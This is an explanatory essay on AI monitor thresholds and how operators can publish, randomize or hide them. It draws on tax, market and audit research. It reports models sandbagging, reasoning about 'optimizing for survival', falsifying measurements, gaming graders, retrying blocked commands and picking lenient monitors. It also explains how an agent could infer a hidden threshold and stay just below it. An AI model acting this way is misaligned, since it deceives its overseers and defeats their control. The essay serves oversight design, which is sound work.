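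OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports the rate of "covert actions", meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of relevant information, across 26 evaluations, but doesn't give separate scores for this test. After training on rules against scheming, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. These figures cover many kinds of deception, so they don't show how either model responded to the threshold in the memo.

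Apollo Research's tests of later models give conflicting results. OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex (a safety report published with the model) reports that the model sometimes sandbagged, or deliberately underperformed, on questions in subjects such as biology and chemistry, even when nobody had given it a goal. In some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. But the card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, published a month later, reports no sandbagging without an explicit goal. When that model was given a goal and an incentive to underperform, its accuracy fell by 6 percentage points.

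A six-point drop could mean that the model did slightly worse in every run, or that it scored 40 points lower in 15% of runs and answered normally in the rest. The second pattern would be more worrying, because a few runs might fall below a threshold even though the average stays well above it.

These tests are also limited because their results depend on a stated goal. If a model is told to pursue a goal and learns that a high score would prevent this, it can underperform simply by following instructions. The GPT-5.3-Codex case is more troubling because the model's reason for underperforming did not come from the prompt.

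### Changing the report instead of the conduct

A model can also respond to a limit by misreporting a measurement. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations*, models used a measuring tool and reported the results to an auditor, knowing that regulators might shut the organization down. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and in 21% when its instructions put more emphasis on its goal. For o3, the figures were 0% and 1%. In one run, GPT-5 invented a backup refrigerator and reported its temperature.

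These models resemble the auditors in Gujarat, who reported acceptable pollution without reducing it. But the comparison does not extend to bunching, because Apollo Research's count of false reports does not show whether the false values fell just inside the permitted range. The percentages also changed with the wording, so none of them should be treated as a fixed property of a model.

Models also tend to prefer lenient oversight when they have a choice, as Gujarat's factories did. In the tests in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), models could report their own misbehavior and choose who would monitor them. When they turned monitoring on, most avoided strict oversight by choosing the most lenient monitor available, rather than by adjusting a score. They justified preferring an AI monitor to a human one by saying that the AI was more efficient and their misbehavior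 was minor. Requiring or rewarding monitoring led models to report more misbehavior, but mostly minor cases.

### When detection is only a chance

Instead of stating a threshold, an experimenter can vary the chance that a model gets caught. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) uses a game with two actions. Honest reporting always earns 10 points. An attempt to get around security earns 100 if nobody catches the agent and loses 100 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, the two are equally good when

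100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 10,

which gives *p* = 0.45. An agent that cares only about points should cheat if it thinks the chance is lower than 45% and report honestly if it thinks the chance is higher.

Agents don't know *p*, the chance that cheating is detected, and they start with different beliefs about it. Suppose the true chance is 20%, so cheating would earn 60 points on average. An agent that believes the chance is 60% expects to lose 20 points by cheating, so it reports honestly. Honest reports earn 10 points whatever the true chance is, so the agent never learns that it was wrong. A false belief about detection can therefore keep an agent honest for a long time, but a single successful attempt at cheating might start to change that belief.

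A simpler test is to mention a monitor to some agents and not to others. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examines whether AI models take fewer shortcuts when given a note that a human auditor reviews every file change. It draws on research in criminology, which has found that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. However, this kind of note cannot produce bunching, because making a shortcut milder does not avoid an auditor who reviews every change.

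Mentioning a monitor does not always improve behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes tried to evade monitoring merely because it knew about the monitoring, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned overall than Sol. Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to do so.

### AI analysts and the 0.05 line

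Scientists usually call a result "statistically significant" if its *p*-value is below the well-known threshold of 0.05, which means that a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. An analyst who wants a significant result can try several analyses and report one with a *p*-value of 0.049. If many analysts do this, their reported *p*-values will bunch just below 0.05.

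AI agents that analyze data can be swayed toward a conclusion. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) reports that prompts inviting the coding agent Codex to confirm a hypothesis raised the share of verdicts supporting it from 10% to 90%. The agents kept the same statistical analysis but changed which results they reported, leaving out a rule for judging the evidence rather than relaxing it.

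The article also describes a test of whether Codex could identify which published findings other researchers could reproduce. A prompt that favored confirmation raised its accuracy on reproducible findings from 62.1% to 74.1% but lowered it on the others from 90% to 60%, because the prompt made Codex more likely to classify findings as reproducible whether or not they were.

None of this shows bunching at 0.05. An agent that can reach the desired verdict by omitting a rule does not need to push its *p*-value below 0.05, so a study of *p*-values alone would miss this bias.

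AI analysis is also especially unreliable near 0.05 because small, unintended errors there can change the conclusion. For example, if a model's labeling errors move a test statistic from 1.9 to 2.0, the *p*-value falls from 0.057 to 0.046. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examined research that uses language models to label texts. When the *p*-value from correct labels was just above 0.05, the risk that the models' labels would produce a false positive approached 70%. A high error rate near a threshold therefore doesn't prove gaming, just as a price that speeds up before a trading halt doesn't prove a magnet effect.

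### Recognizing a test without knowing the threshold

In the test with the memo, o3 was told that a threshold existed, but it inferred that the memo might not be genuine. A model that suspects this may ignore the threshold because it expects no real consequences, or behave especially well because it thinks someone is judging it. According to its system card, GPT-5.4 Thinking often recognized the sandbagging scenario as an evaluation and decided not to manipulate its score. Its normal scores therefore don't show what it would do if it believed the threat.

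To stay just below a monitor's threshold, an agent needs to know what the monitor measures, roughly how its action would score, and where the threshold is. It can't learn these things just by recognizing that it is being tested, but it may learn all of them without suspecting a test, for instance by reading its operator's documentation.

When models reason about being graded, which OpenAI calls "metagaming", their ideas are often vague. In one OpenAI example, a model trying to pass used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. In a test on very difficult hacking problems, Astra's metagaming was largely about whether the task had been made impossible on purpose.

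Awareness of a test can change behavior. Covert actions became more common when OpenAI and Apollo Research edited models' reasoning to remove the idea that they were being tested, and rarer when the idea was added. The evidence from GPT-5 is less clear. Apollo Research found that it reasoned about grading in 48% of runs and specifically recognized a test of its alignment in 14%. Across all the tests, deception was slightly less common when GPT-5 recognized a test, but this was due to differences between tests, and there was usually no significant link within a single test. The editing experiment is better evidence of cause and effect, because in unedited runs, whatever made the model aware of the test could also have changed its behavior.

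Awareness of being tested is a growing problem in evaluations of AI systems. In Apollo Research's tests, outputs expressed this awareness in 27.7% of GPT-5.5's runs and 41.1% of Astra's at the same level of reasoning effort, and in 50.6% of Astra's runs at the highest level. Apollo Research concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

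### Thresholds that nobody disclosed

No public experiment appears to have varied whether AI agents know a monitor's threshold and measured how their scores are distributed around it. Theoretical work on hidden thresholds shows how an agent could learn one from past interventions, but it is not known whether current models do this.

The closest observation comes from tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card, the model gained improper access to the correct answers in a prediction task. It could have submitted predictions with almost no error, but chose some with an error of 0.89 "so as to appear less suspicious". Its reasoning seems similar to that of a taxpayer who keeps deductions close to the average to avoid attention. Nothing suggests that the model was responding to a particular threshold, and one case cannot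 show bunching.

Another OpenAI test measured what models do after an intervention. Each run began just after a second model had blocked a command as unsafe and warned against similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, nearly always by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around it. When the obstacle was an access error or a content policy instead, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

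An agent that kept varying a blocked command could locate a hidden boundary. But a retry may just be a clumsy attempt to finish the job, and OpenAI did not test whether repeated attempts brought the models closer to the boundary. Training may strengthen the motive to look for such a boundary. Apollo Research found in a July 2026 study that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models makes them more inclined to pursue whatever they believe their grader rewards.

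An experiment on inferred thresholds could give the same tasks to three groups of agents. One group would know that the threshold is 0.8. Another would know only that a monitor exists, and would learn after each action whether it had triggered an intervention. The third would not know about the monitor. The researchers would then lower the threshold to 0.7 unannounced. If the agents with feedback had been inferring the threshold, their scores should start to bunch just below 0.7. If their scores didn't change, any earlier cluster below 0.8 probably had another cause.

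The experiment would need a large but practical number of runs. Suppose 5% of scores normally fall between 0.75 and 0.80, and bunching raises this to 7%. With about 2,200 independent actions in each group, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Apollo Research used 10,000 runs for the baseline of one test of Astra. People who had not seen the scores would also have to rate how harmful the actions were, because agents can lower their scores without doing less harm.

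## Publishing, randomizing or hiding the threshold of an AI monitor

Until someone runs such an experiment, operators of AI monitors have to rely mostly on evidence about people. Taxpayers tend to stop short of a known threshold, while traders may rush toward one, so it matters whether an AI agent behaves more like the taxpayers or the traders.

### When an agent resembles a taxpayer and when a trader

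If a monitor scores each action separately, an agent whose plan would score 0.85 can choose another plan, and its earlier scores don't carry over to its next action. The agent is then in the same position as the taxpayer, and the main risk is bunching just below the threshold.

An agent resembles a trader when it expects an intervention whatever it does and can still gain something by acting first. Suppose a monitor adds up the scores of an agent's actions in a session and stops the agent once the total passes 10. The agent is moving a customer database and has reached 9.5. Backing up the old records would add 0.6, and so would copying them to the new system. Either step will trigger the stop, so the agent can complete only one. An agent that cares most about finishing will copy the records without backing them up.

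No study has shown an AI agent hurrying in this way, but the motive is plausible. In an online discussion of OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents*, someone replying for the company said the main kind of misalignment it sees is an obsession with "completing the task".

The remedies also resemble those for markets. If the operator holds each risky action until someone has reviewed it, the agent gains nothing by hurrying. If the agent can resume after a short review, it has little to lose from one, like the laboratory traders who faced 30-second halts. Agents that share one risk budget need more care, because each has a reason to use the budget before the others do. For a monitor that scores actions one at a time, taxpayers are a better comparison than traders.

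### The case for publishing

Since August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has run in "auto mode" by default for most individual and team subscribers. In this mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow each action, replacing most requests for the user's permission. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that the user has to approve actions again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress.

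Publishing such rules helps honest users plan. Anthropic also documents how an organization can specify which code repositories, storage and web domains it trusts, so that the classifier stops blocking routine work.

Isolated errors should rarely reach the published counts. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic's figures for auto mode, a 0.4% false-positive rate and a 17% miss rate on actions that went beyond what the user wanted. At that false-positive rate, twenty wrong blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions on average. But a classifier that misjudges a routine command will probably misjudge it every time, so three blocks in a row could come quickly. The documentation helps users fix these repeated errors.

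Publishing a monitor's test results also lets outsiders judge whether it works, even if they don't know at what score, if any, it blocks an action. Anthropic reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission requests. Only 13.6% of them rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. In a separate test with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, the miss rate of auto mode's classifier fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements.

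An operator can therefore publish what the monitor looks for, how often it errs, how often people check its work and what happens after a flag, without publishing the exact threshold. Knowing the threshold would help honest users little, because they rarely see their agents' scores, but it would give a dishonest agent a target.

A threshold is safer to publish when it directly limits the harm. If an agent may spend at most $100 without approval and spends $99, the operator has lost no more than it agreed to risk. But an agent that gets a suspicion score of 0.79, just below the threshold, may have lowered the score without making its action any safer.

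### What secrecy depends on

Hiding a fixed threshold works best when the agent rarely learns how the monitor judged its actions, since each visible block helps the agent narrow down where the threshold is. A monitor that reads records afterward reveals less, but it can't prevent the actions it reviews.

Rewarding a model for avoiding flags during training can also undermine a secret threshold, even if the model never learns its exact value. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks in 2026 and built a classifier to monitor them, which it modified so that the model would not have an incentive to evade it. The simplest such precaution is to keep the monitor's flags out of the reward.

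A threshold can also leak through published documents, because a developer may train its next model on text from the web. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic left specific weaknesses of its monitoring out of the public version of that report to keep them out of search indexes and training data. If a model learns a secret threshold in training, every copy of the model has that information, whereas a trader who learns one may keep it private.

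Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a critique that Claude wrote of the same report and that Anthropic published. Claude objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was especially informative about the model's alignment, and wrote that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

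The gap in the headline lasted eleven months. An outsider would not have learned of this failure from the filters' exact thresholds, because the filters were off. Operators also need to test whether a monitor is running and which activity it covers.

An operator can show the details to a few outsiders instead of publishing them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw drafts of Anthropic's report with and without the redactions when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Its reviewers could then judge whether the public version was misleading. Everyone else has to trust the reviewers, who depend on the company for access.

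### What AI developers disclosed in 2025 and 2026

Companies have mostly combined these policies. In the report that METR reviewed, Anthropic (2025) argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was very low, but some passages were removed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic named several kinds of monitoring, including automatic checks of Claude Code use and of proposed code changes, but redacted one entire appendix.

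In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system sorts alerts by severity and had covered tens of millions of coding sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them during deliberate tests, and none triggered the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This is reassuring about behavior that employees notice, but it can't show how much both employees and the monitor missed.

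The reply on OpenAI's behalf in the discussion of *How we monitor internal coding agents* adds that several monitors, including older models, check each session. An agent that stays just below one monitor's threshold may therefore exceed another's, unless the monitors all make the same mistakes.

In August 2026, Anthropic published the share of internal activity that its monitors read. According to rud.is, the monitors read all of one category of agents' output and sampled the rest, at rates of 25% for consequential actions by common coding agents, 5% and 0.2% for two other groups, and 0.02% for miscellaneous traffic. Of these disclosures, the count of blocks in auto mode comes closest to a published threshold. An agent could learn from the sampling rates how likely a check is, but not which actions the monitor will read.

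### An inspection game

The theory behind announcing a rate but not the individual checks comes from inspection games. In these models, an inspector with limited resources tries to stop an inspectee from breaking a rule. Researchers first developed many of them for arms control. The following example uses made-up payoffs for the operator of a monitor and an AI agent:

| | Agent behaves | Agent breaks the rule |
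|---|---|---|
| Operator inspects | Operator −1, agent 0 | Operator −6, agent −4 |
| Operator does not inspect | Operator 0, agent 0 | Operator −10, agent +1 |

If the operator inspects with probability *p*, breaking the rule earns the agent

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 4 = 1 − 5*p*

on average. Behaving earns 0, so the agent gains by breaking the rule only if *p* is below 20%.

Suppose first that the operator makes no promise. If the agent always followed the rule, the operator would save money by not inspecting, and the agent would then start breaking the rule. In the only stable outcome, the operator inspects at random 20% of the time, the agent breaks the rule at random 20% of the time, and the operator loses 2 on average.

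If the operator instead announces an inspection rate just above 20% and the agent believes it, the agent does best by always behaving. The operator then loses only about 0.2, all of it from inspecting. The operator inspects about as often as before, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the commitment. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves this result for a general class of such games and credits the basic insight to the mathematician Michael Maschler. Game theorists call a rule like the operator's, which chooses between actions with set probabilities, a "mixed strategy".

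The commitment to inspect at random has to be credible, because once the agent behaves, every inspection looks like a waste of money. Braverman and Garg's decision-maker is similarly tempted to abandon a randomized rule. Von Stengel suggests using a "roulette wheel" or similar device with probabilities that others can verify. An AI operator could let an outside auditor check that it did as many random reviews as it promised.

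Von Stengel also studies an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a period, while the inspectee sees each one. If the inspector publicly commits to a strategy, the inspectee behaves as long as any inspections remain, then breaks the rule at every opportunity once they run out. An operator with 100 reviews a day should therefore keep agents from learning when the last review has been used. It can choose the day's cases after the day has ended, or decide at random, separately for each action, whether to review it.

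These results assume that an inspection always uncovers a violation. If reviewers noticed only 13.6% of violations, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, breaking the rule would earn the agent 0.32 on average even if the operator inspected everything. Those testers were approving commands in the middle of other work, so dedicated reviewers would probably do better. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) examines the opposite error, in which an inspector who has announced the procedure may raise false alarms. The results also assume that the agent wants to avoid the penalty, which is less certain for an AI model than for a taxpayer.

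### Random patrols and audit lotteries

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a game of this kind in August 2007. They had too few officers to watch every road into the airport, and an attacker could learn a regular schedule by observing it. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that drew random schedules for vehicle checkpoints and later for dog patrols.

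ARMOR covers some places more often than others. Suppose there are two roads and one checkpoint, and an attacker who gets through gains 2 on the first road and 1 on the second. If the police divide their time equally, the attacker chooses the first road and gains 1 on average. If they spend two thirds of their time there, the attacker gains only 2/3 on average on either road. Pita and colleagues assume that attackers know these frequencies, so only each day's draw has to stay secret. In *Police behaving predictably*, Milind Tambe, one of ARMOR's designers, compares the schedule to "rolling 50 different dice" and says that even someone with the software and all its inputs could not predict it.

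*AI for Social Impact* (Perrault, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that the police used ARMOR for about ten years and seized more guns and drugs after introducing it. Attacks on airports are too rare to show whether it deterred any. The book chapter has better data from Los Angeles trains, where a similar system caught significantly more fare evaders than the usual patrols in a 21-day test in 2013. But the test measured detection rather than deterrence. If random patrols deterred enough people, inspectors would eventually catch fewer fare evaders.

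Brazil's audit lotteries provide more direct evidence on deterrence. From 2003, the federal government chose municipalities for audits in public draws held alongside the national lottery, with an average selection chance of 1.3% per draw. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2016) found 8% less corruption in municipalities that had been audited before than in those audited for the first time. Both groups had faced the same odds of selection, so being audited seems to have changed what officials expected.

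In 2009 the government told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. Avis and colleagues cite a study by Zamboni and Litschig, which found that the announcement reduced the share of local purchasing with waste or corruption by about 20%. A known random rule can therefore change behavior, at least when the chance of an audit is as high as one in four. The lesson from past audits may not carry over to AI agents, because an agent that remembers nothing between sessions can't learn from an earlier review unless its developer trains it on the result.

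### Dividing a hundred reviews

Suppose AI agents take 10,000 actions a day and an operator's staff can review 100 of them. If the staff review only the 100 with the highest scores, nobody checks the other 9,900, and an agent can avoid review by keeping its actions out of the top 1%.

If the operator moves 20 reviews to random checks of the other 9,900 actions, each has a chance of 20/9,900, or about 0.2%. For a series of 500 such actions, the chance of at least one review is

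1 − (1 − 0.00202)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 64%.

Other divisions of the same budget give these results:

| Random reviews a day | High-scoring cases left unreviewed | Chance of review for one low-scoring action | Chance of at least one review in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.2% | 64% |
| 50 | 50 | 0.5% | 92% |

Random checks do little to deter a single harmful action. At a 0.2% chance of review, the penalty would have to be nearly 500 times the gain to deter it. Random checks work much better against a harmful plan that takes many actions, although a reviewer may not recognize one action as part of the plan. If reviewers recognize only one in five of the actions they check, the chance of catching a 500-action plan falls from 64% to 18%.

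To make room for these checks, the operator leaves 20 high-scoring cases a day unreviewed. Suppose these are the 20 lowest-scoring of the original 100, and 10% of them are harmful. The operator then misses two harmful actions a day that it would have caught. If one in 1,000 of the other 9,900 actions is harmful, the random checks find one every 50 days on average.

Without random checks of low-scoring actions, the operator could not tell whether agents had learned to keep harmful actions out of the top 1% of scores. If they had, reviewers would find less harm and the monitor would seem to be succeeding. If 5% of the low-scoring actions became harmful, 20 random checks a day would catch about one.

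Tax data suggest that the cost of a few random checks can be modest. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested ways of choosing 600 tax returns a year for audit, using results from the IRS's 2006 to 2014 random audits.

| How the IRS would choose returns | Unreported tax found | Error in estimating average underreporting | Audits that find almost nothing |
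|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted underreporting | $43.6 million | 16% | 37% |
| Same, with some chosen at random | $41.3 million | 6% | 38% |
| All at random | $12.7 million | 2% | 53% |

The difference between the first two amounts was within the margin of error. Henderson and colleagues found that making 10% of the choices at random cut the error in the estimate by a factor of more than 2.5. But they used past returns, so they couldn't measure whether either method would have made taxpayers more honest.

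Random checks were much less effective as the main method of enforcement in Gujarat. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which the state doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The paper estimates that inspections of factories the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would have. The regulator already had some idea which factories were dirtiest, just as a monitor's scores give some indication of which actions are harmful.

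An operator can also weight the random checks by score. If 10 of the 20 checks go to the 900 actions just below the top 1%, each of those actions has a 1.1% chance of review, and each of the other 9,000 has a 0.1% chance. This concentrates checks where bunching would appear while still giving every action some chance of review.

### Graduated responses and limits on the total

With a single fixed threshold, lowering a score from 0.82 to 0.79 can change the chance of review from 100% to zero. An operator can soften this jump, much as Braverman and Garg's rule does, by raising the chance steadily, for example from zero at a score of 0.5 to 100% at 0.9. Lowering a score by 0.03 then reduces the chance by only 7.5 percentage points, but some actions with high scores go unreviewed. A more gradual increase can also weaken restraint, as Calfee and Craswell found for penalties that start small.

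The operator can combine a slope with absolute prohibitions. In auto mode, the classifier is supposed to never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the organization. A user who wants to take such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Another kind of graduated response depends on past behavior. In the economist Winston Harrington's 1988 model, a regulator moves firms with violations into a group that faces more inspections and heavier fines, and firms can return to the other group by complying. The prospect of moving between groups gives them a reason to comply even if inspections are rare. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory. Participants' compliance changed less sharply than the model predicts, which Cason and Gangadharan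 attribute to people's limited ability to work out the best strategy. An operator should therefore not count on people responding to a precise rule as sharply as a model predicts.

A threshold for single actions also misses harm done through many small steps that each score below it, which a limit on the total score can address. Suppose harmless actions score 0.05 on average and those in a harmful series score 0.5. A limit of 10 points would stop the harmful series after 20 actions, but it would also stop an honest agent after 200. Long honest tasks need a higher limit, or one based on the average score over recent actions.

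Some attack patterns appear only across sessions. rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving toward keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect attacks made up of requests that look harmless on their own. This is worse for customers who would prefer that Anthropic keep no data.

An agent nearing a limit on total blocks can also end up in the trader's position. A mild intervention reduces this risk. Claude Code, for example, hands decisions back to the user after twenty blocks instead of ending the task, so an agent has little reason to rush its most important steps.

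### Watching for bunching

Whichever policy an operator chooses, it should keep all the scores, including those that triggered nothing, and look for an excess of scores just below the threshold. Random reviews can then help show whether agents have actually become more careful, much as the back-checks in Gujarat exposed false readings. If the actions just below the threshold are as mild as their scores suggest, the monitor has probably restrained the agents. If they are more harmful than actions with the same scores used to be, the agents have probably learned to look safer than they are.

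The 10 daily checks of actions just below the top 1% would provide about 300 reviews a month. If 1% of these actions are normally harmful, reviewers would find about three cases a month. If disguise raised the share to 4%, they would find about 12. An operator that investigated whenever the monthly count reached eight would raise a false alarm in about 1% of normal months and have about a 91% chance of detecting the increase within a month.

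The operator could also change the threshold for a small random share of sessions without announcing it. If the excess moves to the new value, the operator can no longer treat the threshold as hidden. If the excess stays at the old value, the agents probably learned that value from documents or in training.
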